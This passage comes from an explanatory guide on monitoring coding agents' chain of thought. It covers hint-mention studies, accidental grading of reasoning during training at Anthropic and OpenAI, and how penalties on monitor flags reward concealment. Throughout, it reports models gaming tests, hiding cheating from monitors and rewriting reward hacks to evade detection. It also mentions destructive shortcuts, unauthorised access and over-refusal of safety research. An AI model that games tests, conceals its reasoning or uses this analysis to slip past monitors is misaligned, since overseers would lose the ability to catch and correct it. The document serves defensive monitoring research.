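Newer models vary widely in how often they mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them current in early 2026. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and the models switched their answers 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 judging the reasons, the mention rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the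 variation.

Young also retested DeepSeek R1 and got a mention rate of 74.8%, compared with Anthropic's 39%, so Young's results don't show that models have become more open since Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of mentions, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Because a mention rate depends on the whole test, a developer should not rely on one from a published study.

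The measured rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. Young also counted mentions with a keyword search, followed by a vote of three language models on the unclear cases. On the same switched answers, this method gave a rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% from Claude. For hints that cited a professor, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. The keyword search accepted any reference to the professor, but Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

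The kind of hint also made a large difference. By Claude's count, the models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5%. The first figure is encouraging for monitoring rule-breaking, although it conflicts with the 19% that Anthropic measured for R1. A developer should plant cues that resemble the misbehaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

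In a separate keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their thinking about 87.5% of the time and in their answers about 28.6% of the time. This difference is Young's most important result for people who can read only justifications.

| Model | Mention rate (Claude's count) | Thinking contains keywords | Answer contains keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
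| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The two models with the highest mention rates almost never mentioned the hint to the user. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, because an answer to a multiple-choice question can be too short to include much explanation. Either way, a monitor that reads only these models' answers would almost never see the hint mentioned.

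Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including some of the year's leading commercial ones. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. This figure depends on both how easily a hint sways a model and how often the model then fails to mention it. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but mentioned them at about the average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and mentioned them least. A model that seldom misbehaves but never mentions it when it does would look good on the combined figure, so a developer should record the two rates separately.

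The newest results come from broader tests than the cue test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's statement that its standard monitorability evaluations show this decline. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI attributes this drop to better alignment and has other evaluations that support that view. But if the flags depended at all on the chain of thought, lower monitorability could explain some of the drop.

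### Reasons that omit a cause but reveal a plan

A low mention rate does not mean that a monitor will fail. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling reasoning unfaithful merely because it leaves out a hint, since this assumes that a model's internal computation can be written as a neat series of steps. The tests also use short questions with simple hints, such as a statement that the answer is C, which a model can follow without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues add that such tests don't separate what a model has to write from what it writes out of habit.

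The evaluation organisation METR tested this objection directly in its 2025 study *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. OpenAI's o3 then served as a detector and was given the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue.

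The detector caught 99.3% of runs in which a model used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs in which a model solved the problem honestly. It caught about 99% even with the simplest clues, which models often failed to mention. If a monitor performed this well on an agent whose edits were bad 2% of the time, about 35% of its flags would be correct, close to the 38% in the opening coding-agent example.

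METR invented an example of this in which the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later it adds 7 and answers 23. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, and a strict cue test would count the clue as unmentioned. But the calculation has nothing to do with the original problem, so a reader can see that the model didn't solve it. When the clues were too complicated to use without written reasoning, METR found at most three runs out of 21,272 that neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

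These results probably overstate how well a monitor would do with a coding agent. The honest runs came from problems the models could sometimes solve and the others from problems they could not, so the detector may have benefited from the difference in difficulty. A very hard problem answered correctly without a proper solution also stands out, whereas a one-line change to a test looks ordinary. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may have made them more open about using them. Even so, the study shows that a mention rate can be far below the true-positive rate of a good monitor.

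Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, evaluate reasoning without using hints. They have a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). Several leading models scored highly on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks. Coverage helps find missing steps, but it can't detect a false motive. If an agent changed the expected date in a test to avoid fixing a bug, reasoning that fully explained how to make the change would still score well, even if it hid that aim. Emmons and colleagues present the method as a complement to tests in which models try to evade a monitor.

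### Running the test on a coding agent

A developer can combine the planted cue with METR's detector by testing the actual agent with the actual monitor. Suppose the developer prepares 500 coding tasks like the date bug, each in two versions. In one version, the project contains a file listing the dates the tests will check. An agent can use the list to write a program that works only for those dates, and the developer can detect this by running the program on other dates.

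Say the agent takes the shortcut in 100 of the 500 tasks, and its reasons mention the file in 25 of those 100. The monitor might flag those 25 and another 35 in which the reasons never deal with how month ends work. On 500 honest runs without the file, it flags 15. The mention rate is then 25%, while the monitor's true-positive rate is 60% and its false-positive rate is 3%. The developer should then run the monitor again without the reasons. If it still catches 55 of the 100 from the code changes alone, the reasons add only five percentage points to the true-positive rate.

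A low mention rate matters most for how the monitor treats silence. Suppose a share *p* of edits are bad, the agent admits to a share *m* of those, and good edits never contain an admission. After the monitor finds no admission, the chance that the edit is bad is

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no admission})=\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)}$$

If 2% of edits are bad and the mention rate *m* is 25%, an edit whose reasoning mentions nothing bad still has a 1.5% chance of being bad, only slightly below the original 2%. If *m* is 90%, the chance falls to 0.2%. The developer should estimate *m* from tests like the one above, because rates measured on quiz answers may not hold for edits. Korbak and colleagues warn more generally that benign-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety on tasks that a model can do without thinking out loud.

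A low *m* is therefore a strong argument for taking the higher of two suspicion scores. The developer should also have the monitor check whether the reasoning leads to the edit, which may catch many bad edits, as METR's detector did, whereas looking for confessions will miss most of them. If the thinking discloses far more than the justification does, access to it is worth paying for or switching models to get. If the monitor still flags good and bad edits about equally often after these changes, the developer should stop scoring reasons for this kind of task and check results instead.

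A good result before optimization may not last. Dhoot and Hao also gave the models coded hints, some of which a model could decode without writing anything. The models usually wrote out their decoding anyway, and in every combination of model and task, they hid the hint in at most 30% of the cases where they followed it. Because the models didn't have to write out their decoding of the easier codes, Dhoot and Hao warn that they could stop doing so if developers optimized them against a monitor.

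## Finding where optimization pressure enters

A developer can optimize an agent against a monitor without meaning to. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had sometimes accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the programs that grade their models during training. Optimization pressure can also enter without a grader, so developers should look for every way the wording of a reason could influence what the model learns or which model they deploy.

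| Route | How the pressure arises | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward computed from the reasons | Some wordings earn more than others | The reward changes when only the reasons change |
| Grader that sees the reasons by mistake | The grader's opinion of the reasoning leaks into its score for the result | The grader's exact input contains the reasoning |
| Reward on outputs | Habits learned for the answer spread to the reasoning | Reasoning that no grader reads starts to resemble polished answers |
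| Training on texts by earlier models | The model imitates whatever those models left out | The reasons already omit things before reinforcement learning begins |
| Discarding flagged examples | Misbehaviour with bland reasons stays in the training data | A check of the actions finds bad ones among the kept examples |
| Repairing tasks or choosing models by the monitor's reports | The developer keeps whatever lowers the number of flags | Flags fall, but bad actions found by other means do not |
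| Agent that knows it is read | The agent writes for the monitor | The reasons mention monitoring or grading, or the monitor catches less once the agent learns of it |

A monitor's score in the reward is easy to find by reading the code. It is easier to overlook a term that depends on the reasons without judging what they say. A penalty for long reasoning is one example, since an agent can save words by leaving out an admission. Another is the KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. For a text *y*, the reward becomes

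$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where *r* is the reward for the result, π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training writes the text, π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model was 100 times less likely to openly admit changing a test than to give a bland reason for it. If the model in training writes both equally often and β is 0.01, the KL penalty is 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, larger for the admission than for the bland reason. That difference is small compared with a reward of 1 for passing the tests, but the agent can avoid it just by changing its words.

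This could explain a result from Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute. They told models about vulnerabilities in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so. The model trained with a KL penalty gave unfaithful reasoning when it cheated, while the model trained without one reasoned faithfully. They compared only two training runs, so the difference could have another cause.

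### Reasoning shown to graders by mistake

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that the code computing the reward had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the code passed the reasoning to a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response, so agreeable reasoning could have raised the reward directly.

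The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the same 8% figure for both models. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it is plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

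Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents in which Anthropic exposed reasoning to graders. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid such grading. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that error, but the larger one went undetected long enough to also affect Mythos Preview. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking that all of them kept the reasoning hidden.

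Accidental grading happened again with a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports it in "a small fraction of episodes". According to a news item on the investment site Webull, Anthropic later estimated the share at at least 2.7% and introduced controls meant to bring it below 0.1%.

Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 had become harder to monitor. On mathematics and physics problems with known solution methods, it mentioned the method in its reasoning about as often as other recent Claude models did. But it was better than Claude Opus 4.8 at following instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. The AI Security Institute measured success rates at this of 64% for Mythos 5, 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus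 models, and about the same as Mythos Preview or slightly easier. The similarity to Mythos Preview is not very reassuring, because graders had seen that model's reasoning too. The models also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of graders seeing the reasoning.

OpenAI disclosed its own accident in May 2026. Language models that helped set the reward had read the chain of thought during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found this after building a system to detect such grading automatically and running it on past training runs. The affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5% of episodes.

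Before this disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, and had heard that staff were putting a lot of effort into this. A developer who relies on another company's model should therefore ask whether anyone has scanned its training runs for that pressure.

### What OpenAI tested and what it could have missed

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Graders that saw the reasoning disagreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning disagreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. The monitorability score from Guan and colleagues stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

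OpenAI also ran experiments in which graders put pressure on particular features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change these features substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's post and mostly agreed with it. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect.

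If two graders with slightly different prompts disagree 3% of the time, nobody would notice if access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. Whether that matters depends on how much training the model received, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A 1% effect on 1.5% of those would cover 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published research on how quickly training damages monitorability.

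Redwood Research also assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to its strength. Suppose the effect of the reasoning on the reward has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the whole reward. Training on 50 million episodes would then change the reasoning about as much as training on 5,000 episodes in which the reward depended only on the reasoning. This proportionality follows from the mathematics of a simple training method with small updates. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it, but nobody has published a test at the scale of these models.

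The monitorability score could also miss the loss of rare admissions. In Redwood Research's example, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward in those episodes and nowhere else. The model gradually learns to stop mentioning its goals but keeps them. The rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the score stays flat. The admissions that the grader punished would make up

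$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015$$

of all episodes, or 1.5 in 100,000. The post prints a figure ten times larger, which would be correct if the model mentioned its goals in 1% of the affected episodes. With ten trillion tokens of training, even the smaller share would come to about 150 million tokens.

OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress such worrying statements. Even if it had, the chain of thought would probably still reveal attempts at damaging actions, because the models would have learned to hide only their statements about goals. A monitor that looks for edits to tests might therefore work as well as before. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that a model has bad goals.

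A developer who still has the grader can test whether it penalized candour by having it score pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the reasoning contains an admission. Lower scores for the episodes with admissions would show that it did. Comparing scores on ordinary episodes would hide the effect, because 999 out of 1,000 contain no admission.

After reading Redwood Research's first draft, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but outsiders still have to take some claims on trust because the company has not shared the evidence behind them. Redwood Research writes that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable results.

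### Pressure when no grader reads the reasons

Redwood Research warns companies and activists against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other routes may well have affected these models more. One is spillover from rewards on outputs. If graders reward answers that look careful and harmless, the model may start to write its reasoning in the same style. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research guesses that spillover is an important reason Claude models seem to write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Claude does not strictly separate thinking from answering and sometimes thinks in the answer, where graders read it.

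This kind of pressure probably affects the reasoning a model tends to write more than the reasoning it needs to write to do a task. An agent needs to write almost no reasoning to change one expected date in a test, so a monitor that looks for such edits is especially vulnerable to this pressure.

A model can inherit the effects of optimization pressure by training on texts that earlier models wrote. Anthropic had Mythos Preview imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models early in its training. Those models had learned in a similar way from older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If one model learns to change tests without mentioning it, its successor can pick up the habit by imitation, even if no grader ever sees the successor's reasoning. Fixing a leak in the grading code therefore doesn't necessarily undo the leak's effects.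 A developer can record which models wrote the training texts and measure the mention rate before and after reinforcement learning.

An agent that knows its reasoning is monitored can adapt its stated reasons without any training. OpenAI found that models struggle to control their chains of thought, which suggested that this text was fairly safe from such adaptation. In newer tests, however, Mythos 5 followed instructions about its reasoning far more often when the AI Security Institute tuned the prompt. In SHADE-Arena, a better prompt raised the model's success rate from near zero to 9.2%, because the model mentioned the side task less in its reasoning. A developer who tries only one instruction could therefore underestimate how well an agent can conceal its plans.

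Anthropic also measured how much feedback from a monitor helps a model evade it. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected, so that the monitor would be less likely to catch them. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1–60%, but the monitor still caught each hack often enough to report it as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds with five versions in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the longer test unrealistic because it doesn't train against this monitor. The result is still a good reason to limit an agent's retries after a refusal and, where possible, to keep the monitor's explanations from the agent.

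A model's remarks about grading in its reasoning are a useful warning sign. Anthropic saw more of them while training Mythos 5 than with earlier models, and found that the model's awareness of the grader increased as training went on. But Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it doesn't always write this awareness down, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model is unaware of the grader.

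### What a flag may be used for

A monitor can also create optimization pressure through the decisions people make after reading its reports. Lowering the reward when the monitor flags something creates the most pressure, because the model then learns something from every attempt about what the monitor accepts. This penalty might stop the misbehaviour directly, but the model might instead learn to hide it, depending partly on which gets more reward.

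Filtering creates less pressure if the developer does it only once. In the earlier training example, the agent changed the test in 40 of 100 attempts, and the monitor missed 4 of those. Suppose the developer discards the 36 flagged attempts and trains a new model to imitate the other 64. If the imitation is exact, the new model changes the test in 4 of 64 attempts, or about 6%, down from 40%. This reduction is the best argument for filtering. But the new model has learned only test edits that come with bland reasons, so the monitor misses all of them. Undetected test edits therefore rise from 4 to about 6 per 100 attempts.

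Repeating this cycle many times works much like rewarding the agent for passing the monitor. Anthropic exempts filters that read the chain of thought from its rule against training on such monitoring. A developer can avoid most of the problem by filtering only on the recorded actions, so that a bland reason doesn't make an example more likely to stay in the data.

Repairing a faulty task creates even less pressure, because it removes the reward for cheating no matter what reasons the agent states. If the monitor catches the agent writing code that works only for the tested dates, the developer can add hidden dates to the tests. The cheat then fails whether or not the agent admits to it.

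Repairs also make good use of a weak monitor, since a single flag can expose a faulty task. Suppose the agent attempts a task 16 times and cheats in 6 of the attempts. If the monitor catches only 10% of cheats, and its misses are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the six is

$$1-0.9^6\approx47\%$$

Some pressure remains because developers don't repair tasks on which the agent always conceals its cheating. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe can push a model towards forms they are more likely to miss.

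How a developer corrects a model's behaviour matters. During early internal use, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview taking destructive shortcuts and gaining access it should not have had. It added training tasks that penalised this behaviour but gave no reward for completing the work, so the model had less to gain from doing the same thing covertly. Some of these tasks began after the misbehaviour had happened, and the model learned to admit it. Anthropic also tries to find the cause of a problem before fixing it. When a model began refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, staff traced this to an imbalance between existing training datasets and corrected it without training on any such requests.

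Choosing between a few finished models creates little optimization pressure, but the developer can still choose badly. In the opening example, an agent that had reformed and an agent that had learned to conceal both drew about 30 flags per 1,000 edits. A developer who picks the model with the fewest flags could end up with either, so the developer also needs to compare the candidates on tasks where a program can check the result.

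Human review of a flag creates no training pressure if the reviewer only fixes the agent's work, such as by restoring a test, and leaves the model unchanged. This keeps the monitor informative, but it takes the most labour and doesn't reduce how often the agent misbehaves. Pressure returns if the agent sees the rejection and tries again, or if the company later trains a model on the reviewers' decisions. For most developers, human review and task repair are the safest uses of a flag. Basing a reward on the monitor should be a deliberate choice, made only with another way to measure misbehaviour.

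### Keeping the reasons and one monitor out of training

The code that prepares a grader's input should remove the agent's reasons by default, so that a team building a new task can't expose them by forgetting a setting. Justifications are harder to remove than a chain of thought, because a grader that rates the agent's messages to users also reads any reasons in those messages. A developer can have the agent write its reasons for the monitor in a separate field and hide that field from every grader. Spillover could still affect what the agent writes there, but the graders would no longer directly reward the reasons in that field.

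The developer then has to check that the code works. Redwood Research suggests reading the exact inputs to the reward in 100 random episodes. If a share *q* of episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one of them in *n* random episodes is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
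| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A small manual check would almost certainly have caught the 8% error if whoever read the samples knew what to look for. Redwood Research estimates that noticing it in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable checking process in a couple of weeks. Random sampling is much less useful for rare exposures. Checking at least one episode of every task type would probably work better, since an error in a task's code is likely to affect many of its episodes.

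An automatic scan can cover far more. Redwood Research proposes taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning and computing the reward again. If the reward changes more than it does when the grader rescores an unchanged episode, the reasoning is affecting it. The scan should start before training and continue throughout, because teams add tasks along the way. OpenAI's system detected the accidental grading of reasoning only after the affected models had finished training.

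Developers should also reserve at least one monitor to measure misbehaviour and keep its results from influencing training. Anthropic treats its monitoring and alignment audits much like a test set, the data researchers hold back to evaluate a finished model. When staff find a problem this way, they build a small, fixed test that recreates it and try possible fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the audits nor the test. If the reserved monitor also detects the problem less often after the fix, the fix has probably changed the model's general behaviour and not just its performance on that test.

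In the date-bug example, one monitor could search the training tasks for cheating so the developer can fix those tasks, while a reserved monitor watches the agent at work. The two should rely on different evidence. If both look for the same phrases, an agent that learns to avoid them will evade both monitors, even though the reserved one never influenced its training. A reserved monitor that compares recorded edits with the specification would be less likely to fail this way.

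Reserving a monitor perfectly is hard because the people who design the training usually know what the monitor looks for. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Goodhart's law also works subtly, since people who know what they will measure are likely to manage it. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings indirectly influence training. A developer can record every training decision that follows from a reserved monitor's findings. After several such decisions, the monitor no longer provides independent evidence, and the developer needs a new one.

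## Estimating whether training will favour concealment

A developer considering penalising flagged attempts can estimate beforehand which behaviour would earn the most reward under the penalty. This requires rough figures for how often honest work succeeds, how often the monitor flags each kind of cheating, and how much concealment reduces the agent's performance.

### Three strategies for the date bug

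Suppose the agent earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 for each flag. It can try an honest repair, which works 30% of the time. It can change the test and openly admit it, or change the test and give a bland reason. Cheating always passes the tests, but concealment costs the agent 0.10 in performance, perhaps because it can't reason as freely. These numbers are all illustrative. If *s* is the chance of passing, *c* the performance lost, φ the chance of a flag and λ the penalty per flag, the expected reward is

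$$R=s-c-\lambda\varphi$$

| Strategy | Passes the tests | Performance lost | Flagged | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0.30 |
| Open cheating | 100% | 0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 100% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.85 |

The monitor makes open cheating unprofitable, but concealed cheating earns almost three times as much as honest work. Honest work pays better only if

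$$s_{\text{honest}}>1-c-\varphi_{\text{concealed}}$$

If only one number changes, honest work earns more than concealed cheating when honest work succeeds more than 85% of the time, when concealment lowers the reward by more than 0.65, or when the monitor flags concealed cheating more than 60% of the time. Smaller changes can have the same effect when combined. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, concealment lowers the reward by 0.20, and the monitor flags concealed cheating 25% of the time, honest work earns 0.60 and concealed cheating earns 0.55.

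The 60% threshold is much higher than survival requires, since a monitor survives as long as it flags bad edits more often than good ones. A monitor that caught half of all concealed cheats would be a very useful filter for a human reviewer, but using it in this reward would still teach the agent to conceal its cheating.

With no penalty, open cheating earns 1 and concealed cheating earns 0.90, so the agent gains nothing by hiding. Concealed cheating earns more than open cheating once the penalty exceeds about 0.11, but honest work doesn't until the penalty exceeds about 0.74. A cautious developer who starts with a small penalty may therefore train the agent to conceal its cheating instead of working honestly.

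A very large penalty might seem to solve the problem, but the monitor also flags some honest work. If it flags 3% of honest attempts, the penalty has to satisfy

$$\lambda>\frac{0.90-0.30}{0.05-0.03}=30$$

At a penalty of 30, honest work and concealed cheating both earn a reward of −0.60, and an agent that gives up without editing anything earns 0. If the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty can make honest work earn more than concealed cheating.

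### How training finds a rare strategy

An agent may almost never conceal at first, but training involves many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the developer can calculate the chance that at least one conceals in the same way as the chance that a random sample includes an episode with exposed reasoning. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation for harmful outputs that a small test would miss. If 1 attempt in 10,000 conceals, a test of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including one. A training run of 100,000 attempts has a 99.995% chance and will contain about ten on average. At 1,600 attempts per step, the run reaches 100,000 attempts in 63 steps.

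Each of those attempts can have a large effect on training. Common training methods compare an attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If 15 attempts cheat openly and earn 0.05 on average, and a sixteenth hides its cheating, avoids being flagged and earns 0.90, the sixteenth beats the group's average by about 0.80.

If each training step multiplies the odds of concealment by 1.1, making concealment 100 times rarer at the start delays it by only about half. Going from 1 in 10,000 attempts to half of all attempts takes 97 steps, and starting from 1 in a million adds 48. Real training is less regular, and usually slower at first, because many steps contain no concealed attempt to learn from.

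Jones and colleagues also offer a way to estimate such rates in advance. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a given behaviour, looked at how quickly the probabilities rose among the riskiest prompts, and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A developer could forecast concealment across training tasks in the same way. However, the method assumes that the model stays fixed and that new prompts resemble the old ones, so it can forecast the model's behaviour at the start of a training run but not after training has changed the model.

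### Selection without any learning

An agent can also get past a monitor without training, by trying several wordings. If 5% of its wordings pass, and they pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

If each wording independently has a 5% chance of passing the monitor, the chance that at least one passes is 14% after three tries and 95% after 59. Codex's limit of three refusals in a row is therefore a real protection. Extra tries help less if the wordings are all alike, and rewording cannot lower a suspicion score based only on the recorded actions.

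Researchers measure this kind of selection by KL divergence, which here means how far the chosen texts depart from what the model would ordinarily write. For the best of *n* texts it is

$$\text{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 2 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms) for the best of 20 and only 10 for the best of 60,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to study what happens when a score becomes a target. They had a large reward model play the part of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then optimized a language model's answers against the small models. The score from the small model kept rising. The score from the large one rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, with *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score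 followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the small model. The best result comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a logarithm in place of the last *d*. It used up far more divergence for the same effect, so a developer can't use KL divergence to compare the pressure from selection with the pressure from training.

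Random error in the score would not explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then half of any apparent gain is real, and more selection still helps. Gao and colleagues concluded that their small models must have had other kinds of error. A monitor that reads reasons has at least one other kind, because the agent can improve the reason without improving the edit.

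Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. With *M* labelled comparisons and a divergence of *K*, the true gain grows roughly as

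$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

More optimization stops helping once *K* passes roughly log *M*, and may then do harm. More labels raise that limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. But the small models in those experiments made errors because they had seen too little data, so the formula doesn't cover an agent that gives the same reasons for good and bad edits.

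### How much the reasons can tell a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a number on this limit. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the agent's reasoning and *Y* the property of interest, such as whether an edit is bad. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. The accuracy δ gained by reading the reasoning satisfies

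$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

where $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about whether the edit is bad.

The proof first limits the improvement in accuracy to the amount that reading a reason shifts the estimated chance that the edit is bad. Pinsker's inequality then limits that shift to the square root of twice the KL divergence between the old estimate and the new one. Averaged over all the reasons, this divergence is the mutual information, and taking the average inside the square root can only loosen the limit.

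If the mutual information is 0.02 nats, the gain in accuracy is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A monitor that was right 60% of the time from the prompt alone could reach at most 80%, even with a perfect understanding of the reasoning.

The actual gain can be far smaller than the limit. For example, if half the edits in a test set are bad, and a monitor flags 10% of the bad edits and 3% of the good ones, its flags carry about 0.011 nats of information. That allows a gain of up to 15 points, but the monitor improves on guessing by only 3.5 points. A developer can therefore conclude more from a low limit than from a high one, because a limit near zero means that a better monitor is not worth buying.

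Accuracy is also a poor measure when bad edits are rare. If 2% of edits are bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. The monitor in the opening example, with its 90% true-positive rate and 3% false-positive rate, is right only 97% of the time if each flag counts as a verdict, yet it would be far more useful to a reviewer. A developer applying the bound should use a test set with similar numbers of good and bad edits.

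Mutual information is hard to estimate for a property that nobody has labelled. Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate the information between the reasoning and the whole output, which requires no labels. They prove that this total is the sum of the information about the property, which a monitor can use, and information about the output that has no bearing on the property. An agent's reasoning might reveal exactly which file it will edit and how it will format the code, but not whether the edit is a cheat. The total would then be high even though none of it would help a monitor detect cheating. For the same reason, a chain of thought isn't necessarily monitorable just because the task requires one.

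The analysis assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. This assumption suits the question of whether code merely passes the visible tests, but it suits questions about motive less well, since two agents could make the same edit for different reasons. If the assumption holds, the reasoning gives a perfect monitor that reads the whole output no further information about the property. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the same information may be much easier to extract from the reasoning than from the code.

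### Two ways for a monitor to fall short

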